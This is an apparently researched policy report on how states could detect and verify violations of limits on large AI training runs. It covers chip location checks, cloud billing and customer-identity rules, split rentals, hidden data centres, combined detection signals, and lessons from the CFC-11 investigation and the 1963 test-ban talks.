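Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, would need at least 37 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply but could not make the signal travel faster, so the chip could not pass as being in Malaysia unless someone had extracted its key.

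A chip that is disconnected from the internet cannot reply to a location check, and a training run inside one building does not need an outside connection. Location checks would therefore work only if the rules treated a missing reply as a reason to inspect. Even then, the registry would give inspectors the chip's owner and last known position, which may not help them find it. A reply also would not show what the chip was computing.

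A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some way of tracking exported AI chips. It would allow pings of this kind, facility inspections or company statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company statements would be the weakest option, since a smuggler would lie. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

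In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared three chip-export bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The main one would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the Chip Security Act is one of the other two, location checks on chips could soon become law. So far, neither Nvidia nor any government appears to have made these checks compulsory.

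An American law would still provide much less than a treaty needs. The United States would learn more about chips sold abroad, but China could not check the much larger number in American data centres, and neither side would get a count of Huawei's chips.

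## Cloud billing, customer checks and financial records

A violator that cannot buy or smuggle enough chips may still be able to rent them. The cloud company records how many chips each customer used and for how long, which is enough to calculate the largest training run the customer could have completed. Few records other than the developer's own logs show the size of a run so precisely. But no government appears to require cloud companies to search their records for large runs, and a state that uses its own data centres leaves no billing records.

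### What a cloud provider sees

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined which of a cloud company's records could help a regulator, partly by interviewing six providers. The table summarises their findings.

| Record | Do providers already collect it? | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Much of it |
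| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Largest possible run | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the cluster working | Type of work | Yes, but the work slows down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Type and amount of work | Yes, but the work slows down |
| Code and data | No | Exactly what the customer ran | Providers cannot normally look |

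Multiplying the number of chips rented by their useful speed and the rental time gives an upper limit on the size of a run. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days could complete a run of about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold of the strictest proposed ban. But the customer could instead have used the chips to train twenty small models or answer questions from the public. Billing records are therefore more useful for ruling out a large run than for proving one. Even a very efficient developer would need about 500,000 H100-hours for 10^24 FLOP, so a provider can rule out a run of that size on any account that rented far fewer hours.

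When a training run uses rented chips, billing records also provide two of the three steps of attribution. The cloud provider knows which building the chips are in and who paid to use them, although the payer may be acting for someone else.

### Telling training from other work

To establish that a training run took place, the provider has to work out what the chips were doing. Heim and colleagues expect the largest training runs to use tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, with a fairly constant workload, regular patterns of traffic between the machines, and little traffic with the outside internet. A chatbot service exchanges data with its users all the time, and its load usually rises and falls with demand. Scientific simulations are harder to tell apart from training because they can also keep thousands of connected chips busy for weeks. The mix of instructions the chips run may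 help distinguish them, since AI work consists largely of multiplying numbers and adding up the results.

Software trained on a public set of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT identified AI work with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in a commercial cloud, because researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to deceive the software. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

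In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had systematically tested software for detecting training against deliberate disguise. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published such a test, using the chips' built-in sensors. Their software wrongly flagged 3.06% of undisguised non-training work, but they tested at most eight chips at a time.

They also point out that a customer renting chips in the cloud cannot alter the sensor readings that the provider sees, because it controls its own programs but not the system underneath. The owner of a data centre could alter the readings unless the chips had tamper-proof hardware, which does not yet exist in a form fit for a treaty.

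### What a run costs to rent

At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, and one of 10^24 takes about 0.7 million. Heim and colleagues estimate that the larger run would take 60,000 H100s 90 days, or about 130 million H100-hours, which implies that each chip does about half as much useful work per hour as assumed here.

Rents vary with the provider, the length of the contract and demand, so the table assumes a range of $2 to $4 an hour. Buying an H100 at 2025 prices costs about $0.90 an hour if the owner keeps it running for four years. The rent also has to cover electricity, buildings, staff and profit. The last column compares each run with what CoreWeave's roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents could do in 100 days.

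| Size of run | H100-hours | Rent at $2 to $4 an hour | Share of CoreWeave's capacity over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | $1.4–2.8 million | 0.03% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14–28 million | 0.3% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140–280 million | 3.4% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 690 million | $1.4–2.8 billion | 34% |

Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that purchases worth tens of millions of dollars usually require negotiations with a sales team. An unknown customer could hardly rent enough computing power for a 10^26 FLOP run without several people at the provider knowing. A 10^24 FLOP run is much less conspicuous because it takes as many chip-hours as 80 H100s provide in a year, which is an ordinary order for a small AI company.

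Providers seldom publish what individual customers spend, but the biggest accounts must be far larger than any of the proposed limits. An alarm set at 10^26 FLOP of total use would go off every few days for a customer with a campus the size of OpenAI's in Abilene, and would soon stop being informative. Billing records are therefore most useful for noticing a new or unexpectedly large customer. For an established AI developer, the provider would have to examine the type of work as well.

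### Proposals for customer checks

Banks have to find out who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). Egan and Heim propose extending it to companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in FLOP, initially around the size of the largest existing models.
2. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and issues warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
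3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider checks its registration, its directors and its beneficial owners, the people who really control it or own at least 25%.
4. The provider asks what the computing is for, keeps records, and reports customers who match a high-risk profile.
5. If a customer has not passed the checks by the time it reaches the threshold, the provider cuts off access.

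If a 100-day run would end just above the threshold, the warnings would come around days 50 and 80, which leaves a little time to stop it. A rule based on cluster size could trigger a warning on the first day, and Heim and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of computing as well as the total.

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers check what customers say about their work and suspend those who break the rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a treaty with a similar scheme, under which providers would have to refuse unverified customers any computing above a set threshold.

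Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because customers tend to use either very little computing or a great deal. This is plausible for a threshold near the amount used to train the largest models, where only a handful of companies operate. It is much less plausible at 10^24 FLOP, where the checks would cover many ordinary businesses and universities.

### The law in late 2026

The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. In October 2023 an executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report such runs by foreign customers. The department published a draft rule on 29 January 2024, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). The rule would have required American providers to verify the identity of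 every foreign customer, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report certain large AI training runs, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* explains.

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the draft did not coherently define the services it covered, gave too little guidance on what an adequate identity check was, and ignored how little some providers know about their resellers' customers.

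In January 2025 the new administration revoked the 2023 order, one of the draft rule's two legal foundations. The other was a 2021 order on foreign cyberattacks. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

American export controls do not fill the gap because the Commerce Department does not treat renting out computing power as an export. A Chinese company barred from buying an advanced chip can therefore often rent one abroad. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 on 12 January 2026 to let the department regulate such remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published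 *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill would only let the department write rules, and those rules would cover access by adversaries rather than the size of training runs.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP to assess its risks and report serious incidents, but regulators depend on the developer's own figure for the compute. Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain. A separate EU energy directive may be more useful for finding hidden sites. It requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power use and data traffic, according to Heim and colleagues.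 That much power can run about 350 H100s, only slightly more than a 100-day training run of 10^24 FLOP needs.

China appears to have no public rule that sets a compute threshold or makes cloud companies report training runs. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to help with state intelligence work when asked, so the government could probably obtain any Chinese provider's billing records. Other parties to a treaty would see those records only if the Chinese government agreed.

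### Splitting the purchase

American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers respond by making several smaller deposits, which bankers call structuring. Someone renting chips could similarly split a large job into smaller rentals, either one after another or at the same time.

Suppose providers report any customer that exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a violator wants to complete a run of 10^26. It could train for ten days with one provider, then copy the weights to the next and continue. This wastes hardly any computing, but the violator would have to find ten providers that each had 29,000 suitable chips free. A limit on cluster size would also catch the violator immediately.

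Running the parts at the same time requires only a few thousand chips from each provider. But splitting a run takes extra compute, so by the earlier estimate the violator would need 18 providers, rather than ten, to keep each provider's share below 10^25 FLOP.

Heim and colleagues consider finding more than ten large providers a formidable obstacle, especially without anyone noticing. But they assume a threshold just above the size of current models. Under the strictest proposed treaty, oversight starts at 10^22 FLOP, which would cost only $14,000 to $28,000 to rent. A violator could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP through about 305 accounts of that size for roughly $4 million to $8 million in total, and no single purchase would look unusual.

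A provider can fairly easily link several accounts in its own data centres because it sees the traffic between them. Linking accounts at different providers is harder. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests looking at how much data a cluster exchanges with outside addresses, but warns that this will be difficult unless providers share information. In INTELLECT-1, a training run over the internet, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a violator could delay the exchanges to make the pattern irregular.

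Providers may also be reluctant to show each other their customer lists, and competition law may forbid it. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The technique would not help if the violator used a different shell company for each purchase, unless the providers had already traced the real owners.

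Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, are optimistic that providers could catch split training runs. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines, which is harder when the training is disguised. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes tracking chips, limiting unregistered hardware, rewarding whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as more promising.

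### What money-laundering controls suggest

Banks have done this kind of monitoring for decades, and their experience is not very encouraging. The US reporting law took effect in the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce it until 1985, and few banks complied before then. According to Egan and Heim, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston that year led to a sharp increase in reports and more evasion by customers. Cloud companies might also fail to comply, since a large customer is worth far more to them than a small fine.

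The system is also expensive. Financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. American institutions file millions of suspicious activity reports a year. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, had about 350 staff and a proposed 2024 budget of $229 million, so it cannot study most of the reports individually.

Some reports do lead to important cases. Wasil and colleagues describe one from the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. But we can learn little from such a success about how many reports are useful or how many schemes the banks miss.

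Cloud monitoring would have far fewer customers to watch, at least with a high threshold. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If they were all in clusters just large enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, there would be about 550 clusters. Software that wrongly flagged 5% of them would produce about 28 false alarms, and investigators could follow up every one. For 10^24 FLOP, there could be up to 55,000 clusters and about 2,800 false alarms, and each new round of checks could produce more. Both cluster counts are upper limits, because many chips are in much larger clusters.

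### Data centres that send no bill

Customer checks work only if the provider is independent of the customer. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer has a strong incentive to help it hide a training run. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases.

Hidden training runs are even harder to detect when a state owns its data centres, because no outside provider holds billing or customer records and the state can forbid its officials to talk. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation. They expect outside methods to reveal only broad features, such as investment in chips and power.

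That investment can leave financial traces. At 2025 prices, the 29,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $900 million, several times as much as renting them for 100 days. The project would also need transformers, cooling equipment and a builder. An order for ten large chillers from a company that claims to run a warehouse would be worth investigating. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and payments to chipmakers, and that investigators could compare these with customs records. The chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost only about $9 million, which many universities and banks could spend on computers without attracting attention.

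Financial traces appear early, often a year or more before training starts, but they are weak evidence of a violation because they show at most that somebody is building a data centre. Shell companies can hide the buyer. A government can also pay domestic suppliers from a secret budget, so foreign banks may never handle the money.

Hiring is harder to hide because few people know how to run training on thousands of chips. Job advertisements could reveal a careless project, and even a careful one might be noticed if well-known researchers stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that the work had become secret. A halt in publishing is a less distinctive sign today because AI companies already leave much of their research unpublished.

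People inside the project, including accountants and suppliers, could provide much better evidence. Wasil and colleagues cite a US programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. A similar reward might persuade an employee of a cloud company to report a suspicious customer. Someone working on a secret state project would risk prison or worse, and would need a safe way out of the country as well as the money.

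## Combining the signals: detection limits and attribution compared with CFC-11

A tip from an informant, a warm roof or a gap in a company's chip records would give investigators a reason to look more closely, but none of these would prove a violation. Combining several signals can shorten a list of suspects from hundreds to a handful, as long as the violator cannot hide them all in the same way. Even then, inspectors usually have to go inside to confirm a violation. States have often refused inspections because inspectors may learn more than they came to find out, and a dispute of this kind is why the 1963 nuclear test ban did not cover underground explosions.

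### Why one test is rarely enough

Suppose one covert site is hidden among 30,000 candidates, the upper estimate for the number of data centres above 0.1 MW, and a test flags 90% of covert sites and 1% of innocent ones. The test would probably flag the covert site, but it would also flag about 300 innocent ones, so each flagged site would have a 0.3% chance of being covert. These rates are illustrative, because nobody appears to have published both rates for a search using satellite images or electricity bills.

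Adding another test helps a great deal if the errors of the two tests are unrelated. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

odds after both tests = odds before × (d₁ / f₁) × (d₂ / f₂)

For each test, d is the chance that it flags a real violation and f is its false positive rate. The odds of a violation start at about 1 to 30,000. Here d / f is 90, so each alarm multiplies the odds by 90.

| Independent tests that must all raise an alarm | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of flagging the covert site | Chance that a flagged site is the covert one |
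|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 81% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 73% | 96% |

Requiring more alarms also makes it easier to miss the covert site. Investigators with two tests could instead follow up every site that either test flagged. They would then have a 99% chance of including the covert site, but would also need to check about 600 innocent ones.

### When one disguise defeats both tests

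Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. That may be true of some covert sites, but both methods can mistake the same innocent buildings for data centres. At about 1 MW, their lists of possible false positives for each method include hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A building that needs a lot of cooling around the clock is likely to have a fairly steady load as well.

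Even a moderate overlap between the two tests' errors removes most of the benefit of combining them. If the power test wrongly flagged 30% of the innocent buildings that the image test had flagged, instead of 1%, about 90 innocent buildings would remain on the list. A site flagged by both tests would then have less than a 1% chance of being the covert one, compared with 21% if the errors were unrelated.

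A violator could also create the overlap deliberately by putting the chips in a working paper mill. Such a mill normally has cooling towers, a substation and a large steady load, so this one step would defeat both tests.

This matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a country has a hidden site, inspect every building that either test flags, and find no violation. If the tests fail independently, they would both miss a real site only 1% of the time, so the chance that one exists falls to about 1%. But if half of all violators use a disguise that defeats both tests, the chance falls only to about 34%.

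Investigators therefore need evidence that the same disguise would not affect. Hiding chips in a paper mill does not explain why they are missing from a manufacturer's records, and the people who installed them still know where they are. Such evidence can also narrow the search. If chip records correctly pointed to one province with 500 candidate buildings, a building there that both tests flagged would have a 94% chance of being the covert site, provided the two tests' errors were independent. CFC-11 investigators narrowed their search similarly, from a global rise in emissions to eastern Asia and then to named companies.

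Vibration sensors have to be close to a site, so they are more useful for checking a suspect building than for finding one. Intercepting internet traffic would probably reveal little, because chips at a single site exchange results over an internal network.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the evidence for CFC-11 emissions with the four kinds of evidence for AI training. The figures for images, bills and chip records assume one violator at a single site.

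| | CFC-11 in the air | Satellite images | Electricity | Chip records | Cloud records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest violation seen | Rise of 10–14 Gg a year worldwide, 6 Gg in eastern China | About 10 MW if undisguised (2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days); sites of 17–170 MW might stay hidden | Bills: about 100 MW, less reliably 1–10 MW. Meter at a known site: no tested limit | 2–4 × 10^27 FLOP with public records | 10^24 FLOP or less on one account; much more if split between providers |
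| Time to detection | 5 years, and 6 to locate the region | Months before training starts, if analysts know where to look | Bills: at least one billing period. Meter: about a day in simulations | More than 2 years before the public learned of the Supermicro scheme | Same day, if the provider checks |
| Share of the world covered | All of it for the total, a few regions for tracing | All in principle; surveyed sites hold 46% of AI computing capacity | Only places where utilities or owners share data | 78% of capacity sold, traced to named companies | Rented chips only, and no known legal duty to search for large runs |
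| Access needed | None to the violator's territory | None | Utility or data centre owner | Company reports; chip makers' sales records for more detail | Cloud provider |
| Confidence about place | High for a group of provinces, none for a factory | High | High | Low | High |
| Confidence about owner | None from air data; the field inquiry named companies | Low | Medium, as the customer may be a front | High for the first buyer, low after resale | Medium, as the customer may be a front |
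| Confidence about act | High that someone was making CFC-11 | Low | Low from bills, medium from a meter | Low | Medium; high that a run was below a certain size |

The air measurements gave strong evidence of banned CFC-11 production but could not locate a factory. Satellite images can identify the exact building that houses AI chips, but they show almost nothing about what the chips are computing. This difference comes largely from what the rules ban. Making CFC-11 was itself illegal, so evidence of new production was evidence of a violation, whereas owning a building that draws 10 MW is legal unless the treaty says otherwise.

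### Why CFC-11 left a better trail

If CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years, about 91% of a release is still in the air five years later, whereas a training run leaves no thermal trace once it ends.

The wind also carried CFC-11 to Gosan and Hateruma, where scientists could measure it without China's cooperation. Heat and power swings fade too close to their source to be measured from another country. A satellite can observe sites across a border, but only where its operators point it.

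The background was also much smaller for CFC-11, which had almost no lawful new sources. The unexplained rise of 13 Gg a year equalled 24% of earlier emissions, whereas the 29,000 H100s needed for a 10^26 FLOP run are 0.14% of the world's stock, and nearly all the rest have lawful uses.

Illegal CFC-11 production went on for years, whereas a large training run might last 100 days. Construction and purchasing take a year or more, so they give investigators more time than the run itself, unless the violator fits out an existing building or uses a declared data centre.

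Late detection is also less useful for AI than it was for CFC-11. Exposure helped stop further CFC-11 emissions, though it could not remove the gas already released. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that a system which detects a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

Finally, in the CFC-11 case, China's government accepted that private companies had broken the rules and took action against them. If a government ran a secret training project itself, the authorities best placed to investigate it would also be hiding it.

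### Where analysts disagree

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: bringing all new chips into monitored facilities, making sure those facilities follow the rules, and finding undeclared facilities. They ask how small a facility can be before each task becomes infeasible, and conclude that finding undeclared facilities becomes infeasible first as the size threshold is lowered.

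Inspectors can monitor known chips individually, so a lower threshold makes the other two tasks more expensive but not fundamentally harder. A falling threshold could eventually make secret chip factories possible, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. If hidden sites go undetected, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Koopmanschap and Barten still do not recommend that researchers concentrate on detection, because progress may be easier on the other tasks.

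Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could easily hide one. They also point out that most data centres have no AI chips, so opening every medium-sized one to inspectors would expose government secrets for little benefit. AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring data centre construction.

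Their argument is strong for chips that haven't been made yet but weaker for those already sold, because public records don't identify the owners of around a million H100-equivalents. Splitting a run may also cost more than they expect. They say spreading 100,000 H100s over 20 sites would be well within a state's budget if it made the run 30% more expensive. The formula derived from Epoch AI's estimates implies that splitting the run this way would take about 80% more compute. A violator would then need about 180,000 H100s, which supports their view that chips are the better target.

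Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about verification as a whole. They propose six largely independent layers:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it, and they treat satellite images only as a supplement. If each layer had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and the layers failed independently, fewer than 2% of violations would escape all six. But a state that controls the building, the staff and the police could weaken several layers at once, much as a paper mill could defeat both images and bills. Baker and colleagues also accept that violators could probably get around the three technical layers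 until researchers solve a long list of problems.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can split training between sites with little loss and that algorithms improve quickly. One version of their plan requires special monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared facility, trusted by both sides, that checks computations without revealing secrets.

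These conclusions are more compatible than they first appear. The optimistic ones depend heavily on access to known chips, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten's pessimism concerns chips that inspectors do not know about and so cannot fit with sensors. The main uncertainty is how much computing power would remain outside the system when a treaty began, and the chip records suggest that it could be enough for a run above 10^27 FLOP. In that early period, Koopmanschap and Barten's concern is the more serious one. The approach of Baker's and Harack's teams would become more realistic later if a registry captured nearly all new chips.

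Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a deterrence proposal that relies on states observing each other's progress towards superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard it is to observe that progress reliably.

### From suspicion to finding

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site because they suspect a violation. At a suspected data centre, they could count chips, check serial numbers against sales records, copy the computing logs and question staff. This evidence could connect the building to an owner and then to a particular training run.

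The visit has to happen quickly, because a run with 40 days left could finish while diplomats argue over access, and the operator could use the time to delete logs or remove equipment. American and Singaporean officials did not inspect Megaspeed until 2025, although the US investigation began in 2024. Daley recommends a rapid procedure for challenges, with consequences that both sides agree on in advance.

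Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat refusal of a visit as a sign of a violation, and that an AI treaty could make refusal itself a violation. But refusal is weak evidence if innocent states often refuse too. If, for example, 90% of violators would refuse a visit and 40% of innocent states would do the same to protect military secrets, a refusal would multiply the odds of a violation by only 2.25, compared with 90 in the earlier example.

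Whistleblowers can reveal what a building is for before an inspector arrives. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal those people are. If each of 200 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. The organisers of a secret project would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower.

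Insider evidence has exposed hidden weapons work before. For several years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear programme from inspectors. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the hidden work came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. The defection was a matter of luck, which is why Baker and colleagues want programmes that give insiders a reason to report and a safe way to do it.

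### The test-ban dispute of 1963

The negotiations for a complete nuclear test ban had a similar problem with false alarms. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. In 1958, experts from both sides concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* estimates that unidentified tremors of that size or greater might still lead to as many as 100 inspection requests a year.

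The United States initially wanted 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that this figure came from the idea of checking 20% of the unidentified tremors there. The United States later considered eight to ten enough to deter cheating, and by February 1963 it was asking for seven, according to a chronology in Time. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union offered two or three.

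Suppose there were 100 unidentified tremors a year, inspectors chose among them at random, and the Soviet Union secretly carried out five tests.

| Inspections a year | Chance of inspecting any one test | Chance of inspecting at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 67% |
| 7 | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |

Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so the real chances would have been higher. But no calculation could determine how high they had to be. Daley points out that each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept.

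A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made matters worse. In late 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number with a Soviet minister without an interpreter. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Soviet side thought Dean had offered two to four, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev accepted the supposed offer, and Kennedy had to explain that the United States had not made it.

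On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The treaty signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. It left out underground tests, and both countries continued them.

Khrushchev had repeatedly called the inspections spying, and his suspicion had some basis. Burr and Montford report that American officials did see inspections as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

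Combining signals would be especially valuable if an AI treaty limited inspections in this way. If a single test produced 300 false alarms, seven inspections would have only about a 2% chance of reaching the covert site. Two independent tests would leave about four sites, so seven inspections could cover them all.

### What inspections reveal

Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, a deal will deter cheating when

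S × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes it. S is the benefit from the deal that a cheater would lose, G is the gain from succeeding, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 2. Monitoring would then need at least a 50% chance of exposing the programme. If G, the gain from success, rose to 50, the minimum would be 75%. A state that expects a secret AI project to bring a decisive advantage would therefore need very close monitoring.

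Close monitoring can make a deal less safe for the state that accepts it. If inspectors learn where its forces are weak, the other side might gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The model therefore also has a maximum safe level of openness. No deal is possible if that maximum is lower than the minimum needed to deter cheating.

Coe and Vaynman use the model to explain why Iraq obstructed inspections after it had ended its weapons programmes. Inspectors wanted to see places including Saddam's palaces and his bodyguards' offices, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

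Agreements between the world wars show how states can sometimes avoid the problem. The naval powers limited battleships without inspections because the ships were huge, took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which were harder to tell apart from civilian manpower and aviation. Britain also feared that inspections would reveal how few supplies it had.

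Very large data centres are harder to hide. A 10^27 FLOP training run at a single site needs roughly 490 MW of capacity, so satellites might be enough to monitor a ban at that level if violators could not hide or split their sites. A 10^24 FLOP run needs only about 0.5 MW, so verifying a ban at that level would require far more access. States may therefore find a stricter limit harder to accept, even if they agree about the danger.

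*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the overlap between civilian and military technology affects such agreements. A treaty needs more monitoring when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that monitoring exposes more when they are closely intertwined. AI chips present both problems, because the same cluster may serve customers, train models and analyse intelligence.

The model leaves out false alarms against innocent states, which is an important gap for this purpose. With AI, false alarms would lead to many of the inspections, and each visit could expose secrets even if the state had done nothing wrong. Lowering a test's false positive rate would therefore make a treaty safer for compliant states, as well as saving inspectors' time.

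Inspectors can also limit what they learn. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible partly because negotiators gave up on inspections anywhere at any time. The Americans instead proposed access to one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The equivalent for a data centre might be a meter that reports only whether a large training run is under way.

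Daley calls this property "filterability" and doubts that anyone can yet guarantee it against a determined state. Years of simple compliance reports could still reveal how often a laboratory trains new models or how reliable its computers are, especially if an intelligence agency combined them with satellite images and hiring records. Better AI tools would make such inferences easier, so a state might share less data as the other side got better at analysing it. Daley suggests that both countries jointly test monitoring methods before negotiating limits, and measure what each method leaks as well as what it detects.
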